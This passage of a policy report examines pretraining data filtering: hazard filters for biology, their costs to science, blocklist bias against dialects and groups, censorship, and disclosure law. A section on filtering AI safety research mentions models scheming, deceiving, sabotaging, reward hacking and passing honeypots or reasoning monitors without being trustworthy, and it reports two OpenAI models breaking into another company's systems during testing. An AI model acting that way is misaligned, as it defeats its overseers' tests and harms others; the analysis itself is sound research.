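Both teams also protected their models by replacing what they deleted. Chen and colleagues drew on a larger pool of documents so that both models in each pair had the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues refilled the final stretch of training so that the share of science stayed about the same. Their reassuring results therefore apply to filtering with replacement, and a developer that deletes material without replacing it could do more damage.

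Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had modest abilities even for their size. The unfiltered one scored 53% on the full set of biology questions, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger model from Meta. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a far more capable model would lose from filtering.

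### What the extra deletions bought

The strongest argument for tolerating false positives is that a stricter filter makes a safer model. The *Deep Ignorance* models allow a rough check of this claim, because the team trained several on the same corpus with stricter and looser versions of the filter. Each row below describes a filter used throughout training.

| Filter | Removed from main corpus | Average proxy score |
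|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 33.7% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | not published | 30.5% |
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 29.9% |

The loosest filter deleted less than 1% of the main corpus and achieved about 60% of the total reduction in the score. Tightening the classifier's threshold lowered the score by about three more points. Deleting everything the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier, lowered it by only another 0.6 points but nearly doubled the deletions from the final stretch of training data.

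The team trained one model per setting, so a difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance. The model with the strictest filter did very slightly better on the multiple-choice questions than the model with the classifier at 0.0105, but scored 0.7 points lower on the 57-subject exam. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that every combination has strengths and that the best one depends on what a developer values.

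Their figures support accepting some false positives, since the stricter classifier threshold produced a real reduction, but they give little support to deleting documents based on a blocklist alone. By Llama's labels, about nine in ten of the web documents that the blocklist flagged were harmless. A second check requiring little compute could have kept many of them in the corpus with almost no measured loss of safety.

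### Larger models lose more

Commercial models are far larger than any of these, so it matters whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous material. They measured how well each filtered model predicted medical articles, then calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict them equally well.

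The largest models trained on filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing if the filter had removed individual medical tokens, or about one-thirtieth if it had deleted whole documents. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size for both methods. Prediction improves slowly as developers add computing, so a 7,000-fold difference in computing corresponds to a moderate difference in quality.

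The largest filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On health questions that people commonly search for, the token-filtered models were at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered one, as graded by another language model. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". These filters were meant to remove medical knowledge, but the example shows what may happen when someone needs knowledge that a filter has removed. The model may invent an answer instead of indicating that it lacks the knowledge.

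Token filtering slightly lowered the largest models' scores in biology, which is close to the filtered subject, medicine, and had no effect on more distant subjects. In a separate comparison of models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical performance. That is a good reason to prefer token filtering where a developer can afford the labelling.

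Document filtering also made it harder to teach a model which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed learned the distinction well, refusing medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did and ordinary questions hardly more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. This was a single experiment on fairly small models, but most hazard filters delete whole documents, so developers should check whether filtering has made their models harder to train to refuse only hazardous questions.

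Methods that go beyond filtering can increase the spillover. In *DETER*, suppressing medical documents also made the model worse at biology. Suppressing only the medical tokens reduced this damage but weakened the safeguard.

The trend could reverse at some size if very capable models can learn enough from the few examples that slip through the filter. Rathi and Radford want experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

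### Biological models without viruses

Models trained on DNA or protein sequences offer a cleaner test of filtering than models trained on text. Every sequence is labeled with its organism, so developers can filter by label without having to guess whether a sentence about a virus is dangerous.

The makers of ESM3, a protein design model, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the open-weight version. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that they also left out sequences from "select agents", pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this version was substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and only slightly worse on other proteins.

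Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from all domains of life. *The time window before biological AI spreads* says that the model's developers excluded viruses that can infect human cells, and that this made it worse at modelling human viruses and making predictions about them. Maiwald and colleagues describe a broader exclusion, covering all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, which include plants, insects and fungi as well as people. If the broader description is right, researchers studying viruses of cassava or honeybees have lost data too, for little obvious gain in human safety.

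The case against excluding every virus is even stronger. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on many kinds of virus, only 0.2% of which infect humans. Excluding all viruses would have removed about 500 kinds from the training data for each one that infects people. The developers kept the viruses and judged the finished model to be low-risk.

*Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* says that technical and biosafety problems have limited the use of the ESM and Evo models in virology. It presents LucaVirus, a model built for viruses. Such replacements reduce what science loses from filtering, but they also reduce the benefit of filtering if anyone can use them.

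Filtering is hard to target when the same prediction can serve opposite purposes. *Decoding viral protein sequences by large language models*, a review, lists "immune escape characterization" among the useful applications. Knowing which mutations help a virus evade immunity helps vaccine designers keep up with it, but it could also help someone make a virus harder to stop.

### The ESM-2 experiment

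In October 2026, AISI published an experiment on how the effects of filtering change with model size, which the makers of ESM3 and Evo 2 had not set out to study. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with the design of ESM-2, an earlier and widely used relative of ESM3, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained one set on all the data and others on data with progressively larger groups of proteins removed. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any closely related proteins from other organisms.

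The team tested each model in three ways. It hid parts of a protein and had the model fill them in. It had the model rank mutations by their effects and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. It also checked how well the model's internal activity revealed which distant parts of a protein touch when the protein folds.

Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins in all three tests, and the damage grew with model size. The damage was measurable at every size when the models filled in hidden parts of the proteins, but statistically clear only in the two largest models when they ranked mutations. Performance on other proteins barely changed in the first two tests and improved by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points in the largest models in the third.

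In one comparison, the loss was almost entirely limited to viral proteins. As the unfiltered model grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, its rank correlation with the laboratory results on viral proteins rose by 0.196 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). When viral proteins were filtered out of the training data, it rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, the two gains were nearly the same, 0.232 and 0.231.

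But "viral proteins" covers very different viruses, and the loss was uneven. These are the results for the largest model when the filter removed all viral proteins:

| Virus family | Familiar member | Laboratory datasets | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae | HIV | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae | Dengue virus | 3 | −0.294, too uncertain to rule out no change |
| Orthomyxoviridae | Influenza virus | 9 | −0.018 |
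| Siphoviridae | Viruses of bacteria | 5 | −0.010 |
| All viral datasets | | 31 | −0.124 |

The filter removed much of the model's ability on HIV's virus family and almost none on influenza's. This is a poor result for a safeguard against pandemics, since influenza is a classic pandemic worry and HIV is a major subject of medical research. It happened probably in part because the unfiltered model was already much better on HIV's family than on any other, so it had more to lose. Averaging over all viruses would have hidden this difference and made the loss look moderate and even.

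The experiment also offers evidence about how broad a filter needs to be. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest (4.8% of the database instead of 0.11%), but in the model with 650 million parameters, its effect on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large. As with the text filters, the first deletions produced most of the effect. But the broad filter's advantage increased with model size, so a developer training a much larger model might have more reason to use it.

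In that model, removing some families also had little effect on the others. A developer could therefore exclude a few dangerous families and keep most of virology in the training data, provided people could agree on which families were dangerous.

However, anyone with the relevant data, most of which is public, can undo these gains by restoring the lost ability for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest of these models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. The low price also helps legitimate virologists who have the skills to do the work, so the filter would mainly inconvenience people who lack those skills, including many bench scientists.

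All of these results come from one model design, with one training run per model and less than a third as many training steps as the original ESM-2. The tests measure skill with proteins, and nobody knows how to convert that skill into a probability of harm.

### Subjects that no test covers

A large loss in one field can easily go unnoticed in a broad exam's overall score. Suppose a filter lowers a model's virology score by 20 points and leaves its scores in the exam's other 56 subjects unchanged. If every subject counts equally, the overall score falls by about a third of a point, which would be mistaken for noise.

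Published tests rarely report how filtering affects harmless knowledge in the fields closest to the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their test of harmless biology. Rathi and Radford counted it as part of medicine, the subject they wanted to remove. Chen and colleagues report a combined result for biology and chemistry. None of these studies separately reports what filtering did to ordinary virology.

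| Subject | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| School and college biology | Little change in *Deep Ignorance*; a slight fall with token filtering in the medical experiment |
| Chemistry and biology combined | No significant drop at Anthropic's chosen threshold; the main casualty of stricter filtering |
| Viral proteins | A clear loss for HIV's family, almost none for influenza's |
| Immunology | No separate result |
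| Vaccine design | No separate result |
| Outbreak response | No separate result |
| Defensive computer security | No separate result |

The four empty rows are a problem because there is good reason to expect losses in at least the first three. The published sample of the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist includes the basic immunology terms "memory b cells" and "complement activation", as well as "inactivated vaccine", "virological surveillance" and "gisaid database". Laboratories use the GISAID database to share genetic sequences of influenza and coronaviruses. The filter deleted any document with at least two listed terms from the main corpus, so it could easily have removed an ordinary report on which flu strains are circulating.

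That doesn't prove the models became worse at these subjects, since the surviving text may contain most of the same facts. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that deleting so much data may change a model in ways standard benchmarks don't detect.

Good tests would need a fairly large number of questions. If two models each answer 100 immunology questions and score around 45%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 points. With 500 questions, that falls to about 6 points. Exam questions also don't represent scientific work well. A filtered model might still define an inactivated vaccine correctly but be much less useful to someone choosing between two vaccine candidates.

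For computer security, it is uncertain even whether filtering helps or harms, because defenders also need to know how attacks work. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offensive and defensive knowledge among the open questions about filtering. None of the controlled experiments discussed here removed hacking material. A developer has already removed such material from the training data of a widely used model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a controlled test of the effect on defensive skills is overdue.

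### Is it worth it for models behind an interface?

A company that keeps a model on its own servers has other ways to prevent misuse, and developers disagree about whether filtering adds enough protection to justify its drawbacks.

An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has argued publicly that filtering training data doesn't work well, at least for chemical and biological weapons. By his account, the company found that removing only very specific information had little effect on what models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more research with search tools. He preferred classifiers that screen conversations, which a company can update when someone finds a new way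 to bypass them.

A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team replied that outsiders couldn't evaluate this without more details, such as how good the filter was and whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects. In his own project, adding extra general biology text had prevented most of the damage. He also asked whether the company had run these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

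The objection is fair. Anthropic's only detailed public results, those of Chen and colleagues, are more encouraging than the employee's account, but the two don't contradict each other. A reduction of 2.9 points with no measurable damage could reasonably count as a success in a research post and as too little protection for a commercial model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* somewhat supports the sceptical side, finding that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

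O'Brien and colleagues doubt that conversation screening can stop every attack, and think a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge could be a useful second layer of defense. Rathi and Radford argue that a very capable filtered model might work out some of the missing knowledge for itself, but would have to reason at length to do so, which would give the screening software more to detect.

The disagreement over search tools is harder to resolve. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about dangerous biology when given the relevant abstract, so filtering may do little to hinder an attacker who already has the right documents. In 2025 the team argued that such an attacker would gain little from the model, since he could read the documents himself. One team member has since withdrawn that argument because AI agents now do far more than find and summarise text.

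The same result is good news for scientists. If filtering has thinned out the hepatology papers in the training data, a hepatologist can still give the model the papers she cares about, and it can probably use them. This only helps with papers she knows about or can find, and it won't give the model the background that might prompt an unexpected connection. The test was also easy by design, since the team asked for questions that would be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The results show that filtered models can read a paper, but not that they can reason like a specialist in the field.

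A developer can try to close the gap by training the finished model to handle supplied documents on dangerous subjects badly. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's internal processing of selected topics, did this. But if the selected topics were too broad, it could also block the hepatologist's workaround.

Most people in this dispute would probably accept a compromise that gives the public a filtered model and vetted scientists one with the full knowledge. Rathi and Radford propose this for closed models, and say that a developer could add the dual-use material back without training from scratch. The *Deep Ignorance* team member made a similar suggestion and guessed that more than 99% of users would need only the filtered version.

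Anthropic is exploring another route to the same end. In 2026 it called filtering "a blunt instrument" because filtering produces a single model with a fixed set of capabilities. The company has shown that a developer can instead confine dual-use knowledge to a removable part of the model, so one training run could serve both groups.

Either arrangement would make false positives less harmful, since a wrongly flagged paper would remain available to some users. But the developer would still need good criteria for deciding which documents belong in the restricted part, and a student in a country without a vetted laboratory would still get the model without the hepatitis paper.

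## Can a filter quietly remove a field, a viewpoint or a group?

A model loses some detail when a filter wrongly deletes scattered documents. The damage is worse if the mistakes cluster on one research field, one side of an argument or one group of people. That could happen by accident, if the words on a filter's list are associated with a group or topic. It could also happen because a developer adds subjects unrelated to weapons, or because someone builds a filter to suppress a field, viewpoint or group. The evidence is strongest for accidents, but nearly all of it comes from filters for sexual and abusive text.

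### The word list behind C4

When Google researchers built C4, a web corpus based on an April 2019 crawl, they deleted every page containing a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without that step and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

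The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%, but 21% of the text. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages about 430. A single listed word was enough to delete a page, and a long page is more likely to contain one. The chunk rule in *Deep Ignorance* makes long documents more likely to be removed in much the same way.

The team sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

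To find out whose writing the list had removed, the team used a program that estimates a text's dialect. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets, so it may have mislabeled some sexual or abusive pages as African American or Hispanic-aligned English, which would exaggerate the gap.

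As with a small research field, reading a random sample of the deletions would probably not have revealed this, because African American English made up only about 0.6% of the deleted pages, judging by the published shares.

The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The team read a sample of the removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless. Most of these removals were therefore the kind the list's users wanted, but the list also removed legislative debates on same-sex marriage.

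Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists to filter web corpora. They warned that models trained on the filtered data would perform poorly on text from and about minorities, though they didn't train models to test this.

### The same list in 2026

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested the C4 word list again, along with three other training filters: a list of slurs and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. It also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen conversations with a chatbot. The test data was about 103,000 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team used software to find sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin, then compared how often each system flagged text that mentioned each group.

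| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Slur list (Hatebase) | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Toxicity classifier (Dolma) | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Abuse classifier (HateBERT) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Guardrail from Meta (Llama Guard 3) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| Academic guardrail (MD-Judge) | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Guardrail from Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

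The paper's figures are more mixed than its conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. Among the four training filters, only the C4 word list flagged transgender mentions much more often than cisgender ones, and the slur list flagged transgender mentions less often. The C4 list also flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men.

It flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, while the slur list flagged 0.2%. Figures this extreme may reflect a batch of similar adult pages in the sample rather than how people generally write about Central America.

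The percentages also cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so 76.8% is not the share of all transgender mentions that the word list would remove. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each group, and the four filters together flag 100 from each. The word list would then flag about 77 of the transgender sentences (7.7%) and 49 of the cisgender ones (4.9%). But if the filters together flagged only 50 of the transgender sentences, the word list would flag about 38 of them (3.8%), a lower rate than for the cisgender ones. The audit therefore shows that the word list accounts for an unusually large share of the flags on transgender mentions, but it doesn't establish that the list removes a larger share of all transgender mentions than of cisgender ones.

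Two linguistics students on an internship also labelled 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. The team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures aren't false-positive rates for the web. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46 (moderate agreement).

The students also used different criteria from the filters, because the team asked them to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it. One reason the students gave for keeping an advertisement for call girls was that sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, but a developer trying to filter out adult advertising would want that page removed.

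The students also wanted to keep 54 sentences for the political views in them. One was an accusation that the Democratic Party was using asylum to bring in voters. All three guardrails, which screen conversations, flagged it, but none of the training filters did.

### What carries over to weapons filters

Neither audit tested a hazard filter, so the percentages above can't be used as estimates for a biology filter. Stranisci and colleagues list weapons among the subjects that the training filters miss, which is unsurprising because those filters target slurs, toxicity and sexual content.

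The dialect result probably doesn't apply to the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist. Swearing is more common in some dialects and settings than in others, but technical terms like "dneasy blood and tissue kit" aren't tied to any dialect. The *Deep Ignorance* list also requires two terms in a document, whereas the C4 list requires only one.

However, a list of virus terms will flag a lot of writing about communities that have suffered epidemics. "Microcephaly" is on the *Deep Ignorance* list, and the Zika epidemic of 2015 and 2016 caused many cases in north-eastern Brazil. An English-language article about children born there with the condition would trigger the blocklist if it contained just one other listed term. HIV terms could similarly flag writing about gay men and southern Africa.

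A filter for chemical weapons might remove testimony from survivors. A short article about the 1988 gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja could easily repeat the names of several poisons. Chen and colleagues' test, which measures the density of dangerous substances' names in a text, could score that article higher than a long chemistry textbook.

A hazard filter could also unintentionally bias what a model learns about a debate. In *Deep Ignorance*, the instructions for labelling web pages leaned towards treating technical text about Covid as hazardous. Part of the argument that the virus came from a laboratory rests on details of how scientists modify coronaviruses. A filter might delete those technical arguments and keep newspaper commentary that dismisses or repeats them, so the training data would cover the controversy but little of the evidence.

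Nobody has measured any of these effects for a hazard filter. A developer could measure them with fairly little effort by comparing removal rates for different countries, patient groups and sides of a dispute, as Dodge and colleagues did for dialects.

Replacing a word list with a classifier may not solve the problem. In the 2026 audit, the two classifiers among the training filters flagged transgender mentions no more often than cisgender ones, but one of them flagged almost nothing. The three guardrails, which are language models that use context, had gaps between the two kinds of mention that were proportionally about as large as the word list's. Two of the three also showed moderate agreement with the word list on which sentences to flag.

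### Removing research on AI itself

A developer that has built a hazard filter can extend it to a new subject by adding labelled examples. Anthropic's experiment was about weapons, but Chen and colleagues ended their post by proposing to filter out AI research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to misbehave. Their examples include scheming, deception, sabotage and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A model can learn such strategies in training and use them later, even if its prompt doesn't mention them. Chen and colleagues suggest that removing these papers, and documents that encourage such behaviour, might make models less able and less inclined to misbehave in these ways.

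In 2026, Rathi and Radford similarly said they would consider filtering out material on alignment and on how developers evaluate models. This could include information about honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems nobody is watching, and about software that monitors a model's written reasoning. Training on descriptions of such tests may make it easier for a model to pass them without being trustworthy.

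They also mention reducing the number of stories in which AIs turn against people, since a model trained on many of them may act that way. They expect their filtering results to extend to these subjects but didn't test this. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues report removing such research from the training data of a released model.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment in which filtering out discussion of misaligned AI improved the models' behaviour less than adding artificial documents about AIs that behave well. Many of those documents describe an AI that considers doing something wrong and then decides against it, so they keep the idea of misbehaviour in the training data. The paper still describes a possible role for removing especially harmful examples.

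A member of that team has said publicly that the team doesn't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. He expects such filtering would make models much worse at reasoning about AI, which would hurt both safety research and the advice models give policymakers. Another objection is that the filter could backfire, because a model that already understands reward hacking may be better able to recognise and correct cheating that a developer's training accidentally rewards.

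The loss could be considerable for people who study AI safety. A researcher might ask a model to design a honeypot, look for signs of cheating in a log or find flaws in a monitoring system. A model trained without the relevant papers might suggest a test that earlier researchers had found useless. The researcher could supply those papers herself, but only if she knew about them.

The developer could give vetted safety researchers an unfiltered version of the model, as Rathi and Radford propose for dual-use science. That wouldn't help a journalist or a civil servant who asks the public version whether an AI could deceive its testers.

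This expansion also creates a stronger conflict of interest than filtering weapons material does. Much of the research on deception and reward hacking describes failures in the developers' own products. A company could have good safety reasons for removing these papers and still benefit commercially from a model with less information about those failures.

The boundary would also be hard to draw, because no benchmark comparable to WMDP defines which AI research is hazardous. Filtering with a word list made from the terms in Chen and colleagues' proposal would probably remove their own post from the training data.

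### Filters built to suppress

Ball and Hackemann argue that whoever sets the goal of an alignment method can use it for their own ends. The technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a historical event. They acknowledge that societies disagree about what counts as misuse, so they define it narrowly. It must either violate internationally recognised human rights or benefit a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision. Deleting accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre meets this definition, while deleting instructions for growing a pathogen does not.

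Their best evidence about training data comes from China, whose official standard covers political content as well as safety. They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information and compile keywords to detect it. The state also supplies approved material, such as the "mainstream values corpus" that the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has developed for training models.

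Censorship can affect models built by companies that never chose to censor anything. Researchers have found that Western models avoid some subjects when people write in Simplified Chinese, and Ball and Hackemann attribute this to state censorship of the available text. An audit of a Western developer's filter would miss this problem, because the missing text never reached the filter.

None of their examples from elsewhere shows anyone using a pretraining filter to remove a viewpoint, and most involve other methods. They cite reports that governments in Russia, Belarus, Iran, Vietnam and Thailand have intervened in AI models or tried to develop ones that fit their political agendas. They also cite pressure from the Trump administration in the United States to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. Finally, they describe how Elon Musk changed the answers of Grok, his company's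 chatbot, to match his political views. He apparently did so through the system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation.

Ball and Hackemann concede that pretraining filtering takes the most effort to abuse. It requires access to the training process, considerable expertise and enough computing power to train a model from scratch. Changing a system prompt takes almost no effort and works immediately, so someone who wanted to censor a model quickly would probably do that instead.

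But this comparison assumes that the censor has to pay for a new training run. A developer that is about to train a model anyway could add a few hundred names or events to an existing word list at almost no extra cost. The expense of training is a barrier for outsiders, but it offers little protection against developers or against governments that can pressure them.

Filtering may also appeal to a patient censor because it changes a model more deeply than later controls do. Ball and Hackemann call its changes "fundamental" and describe controls on a finished model as superficial. They say that blocking keywords and websites can easily remove particular facts or events, while classifiers can remove more abstract ideas and viewpoints. If the censor released an open-weight model, though, users could fine-tune it on the missing material, a weakness that also troubles biosecurity researchers.

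The paper also considers the objection that it exaggerates the danger, because a government that wants to control AI can simply ban foreign models, as China has done, and courts in liberal democracies can protect free speech. Ball and Hackemann think the US constitution would probably stop a government from ordering censorship. The constitution might also protect a company that chooses to slant its own model.

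### American rules on ideological neutrality

An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 introduced rules against ideological bias in the AI that the US government buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells federal agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. Contracts for language models must require the models to be truthful and politically neutral, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the models' outputs.

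This rule covers what a model writes, so it affects training data only indirectly. Agencies may ask about pretraining work that affects a model's accuracy only if they decide the standard documents aren't enough. Vought also tells them to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where feasible. His memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its purchasing staff in May 2026.

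A later draft, the General Services Administration's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), mentions training data explicitly. It proposed a new clause for contracts involving language models. The clause, as quoted by the law firm Venable (2026), would ban introducing ideological judgements "through methods such as training data selection". The agency published the draft in June 2026 and took comments until 3 August, so it was not yet binding.

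The revised clause is stricter on bias than an earlier draft, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Contractors would have to "ensure" that a model complies, while the earlier draft only required commercial efforts. The government could test a model without warning and wouldn't have to disclose its benchmarks beforehand. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, the draft also protects trade secrets, which might allow a developer to keep its filtering criteria private.

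The ban on embedding ideology would plainly cover a filter that a developer built to remove one party's opinions. But it covers only intentional acts, and an ordinary weapons filter has no obvious partisan purpose. If such a filter accidentally removed one side of the Covid debate, the ban wouldn't apply.

The draft could also encourage the kind of filtering it forbids. A contractor that fails a bias test could lose the contract and have to pay the reasonable costs of decommissioning the model, up to a cap. If it doesn't know what the test contains, it may decide it is safest to remove contentious material before training.

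### What a user would notice

When Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square, users can at least see that the subject is off limits. Ball and Hackemann cite journalists who watched Yi-large, a Chinese model, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. The replacement revealed both the censorship and the model's ability to produce the criticism. Users can also count refusals, compare them between models and publish the results.

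A gap in the training data can be hard to recognise. When Rathi and Radford asked their medically filtered models health questions, some answers repeated the same word over and over, which any user would notice. Others were fluent but false, including one that said dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A user without medical knowledge would have no reason to suspect a filter, and might attribute the mistake to the usual unreliability of chatbots.

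A missing viewpoint could be even harder to notice, because the model's answers might be accurate but incomplete. If a corpus contains the technical case for only one side of a dispute, the model may present that side as the consensus. Someone whose dialect is missing might notice that the model often misunderstands her, but she couldn't tell whether the cause was a filter, a shortage of text in that dialect or poor training.

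A developer could make some of these gaps visible by training the model to tell users when it lacks knowledge because of a filter. Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment suggests this is feasible. Their token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions well, and they think this is because it only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. A model could use the same ability to recognize when to tell users that the developer had removed material on the subject.

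The notice would be imprecise, since the filtered models were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine. A user might learn that the developer had filtered medicine but not that neurology was missing. The method also worked badly after document filtering, which most hazard filters use. A developer that wanted to hide its deletions would have no reason to use the method.

Outsiders can sometimes discover a silent deletion if they have the data from before and after it. Google had published the scripts for building the C4 corpus, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues ran them and released versions with and without the word list applied, so anyone can now look up what the list removed.

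## What can outsiders see today, and could they check more without spreading the hazard?

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 using its published scripts, but outsiders can't do the same for the corpora behind the leading commercial models because the companies don't publish theirs. Outsiders depend on what the law requires developers to disclose and what developers choose to add.

### What the law makes developers disclose

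The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who sells or releases a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes a box for a general description of measures to remove illegal content, such as keyword lists and classifiers. The notice mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of copyrighted work. The hepatitis study is legal to publish and read, and nearly everything else that a biology filter deletes is legal to read, so a developer can fill in the box truthfully without mentioning its hazard filter.

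Outsiders can't work out from the form how much data was deleted either. Developers report the size of the corpus after processing, and for text they choose one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. *Deep Ignorance* trained each of its models on 550 billion tokens, so the answer would have been the middle range with the strictest filter or with no filter.

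The Commission left out these details deliberately. In its notice, it says it aims to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". It also hopes the summaries will help researchers evaluate a model's limitations and help other companies judge how diverse its training data is, but both tasks are hard without knowing what the developer took out. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which mentions "safety filtering" without explaining it, shows how little a developer may choose to write.

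The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, though models already on sale then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed some other parts of the Act for certain high-risk systems, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

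Regulators can see more than the public. Annex XI of the Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists what a developer must document and give the Commission's AI Office on request. The list includes "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", the number of data points, how the developer selected the data, and methods for detecting biases. That covers the design of a hazard filter. The list doesn't specifically require developers to document how much the filter removed or how often it was wrong, so a developer could describe its method in a paragraph and report neither figure. Some open-source models are exempt, unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk.

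The Commission can ask for more. Since August it has been able to evaluate models and restrict their sale, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It is unclear how actively it will use these powers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament. He complained that the EU had learned from a corporate blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during testing.

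The same report describes new complaint channels, including a confidential one for whistleblowers. An employee could use the confidential channel to report that a company had misdescribed its filter to the AI Office. A hepatologist whose paper had been removed from a corpus could also file a complaint, but she would have to allege a breach of the Act, and removing a harmless paper doesn't breach it.

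The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafting led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the most advanced models. It lists filtering and cleaning of training data among its examples of suitable safeguards, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that sign the code must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before release. A developer that relied on a hazard filter to justify releasing a model's weights would have to explain the filter in that report, and an official could reasonably ask for its recall and false-positive rates, though the public would not see the answer.

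Two relevant California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. One, Assembly Bill 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and why. A developer could comply by writing that it had filtered its data for quality and safety.

Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. The law doesn't mention training-data filters, and developers may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger the public. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A company that exaggerated its filter's recall could therefore be in breach, though it could avoid that charge by publishing no figure.

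| Rule | Who sees the information | Filtering criteria | Volume removed | Error rates | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Everyone | General description, for illegal content only | No | No | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
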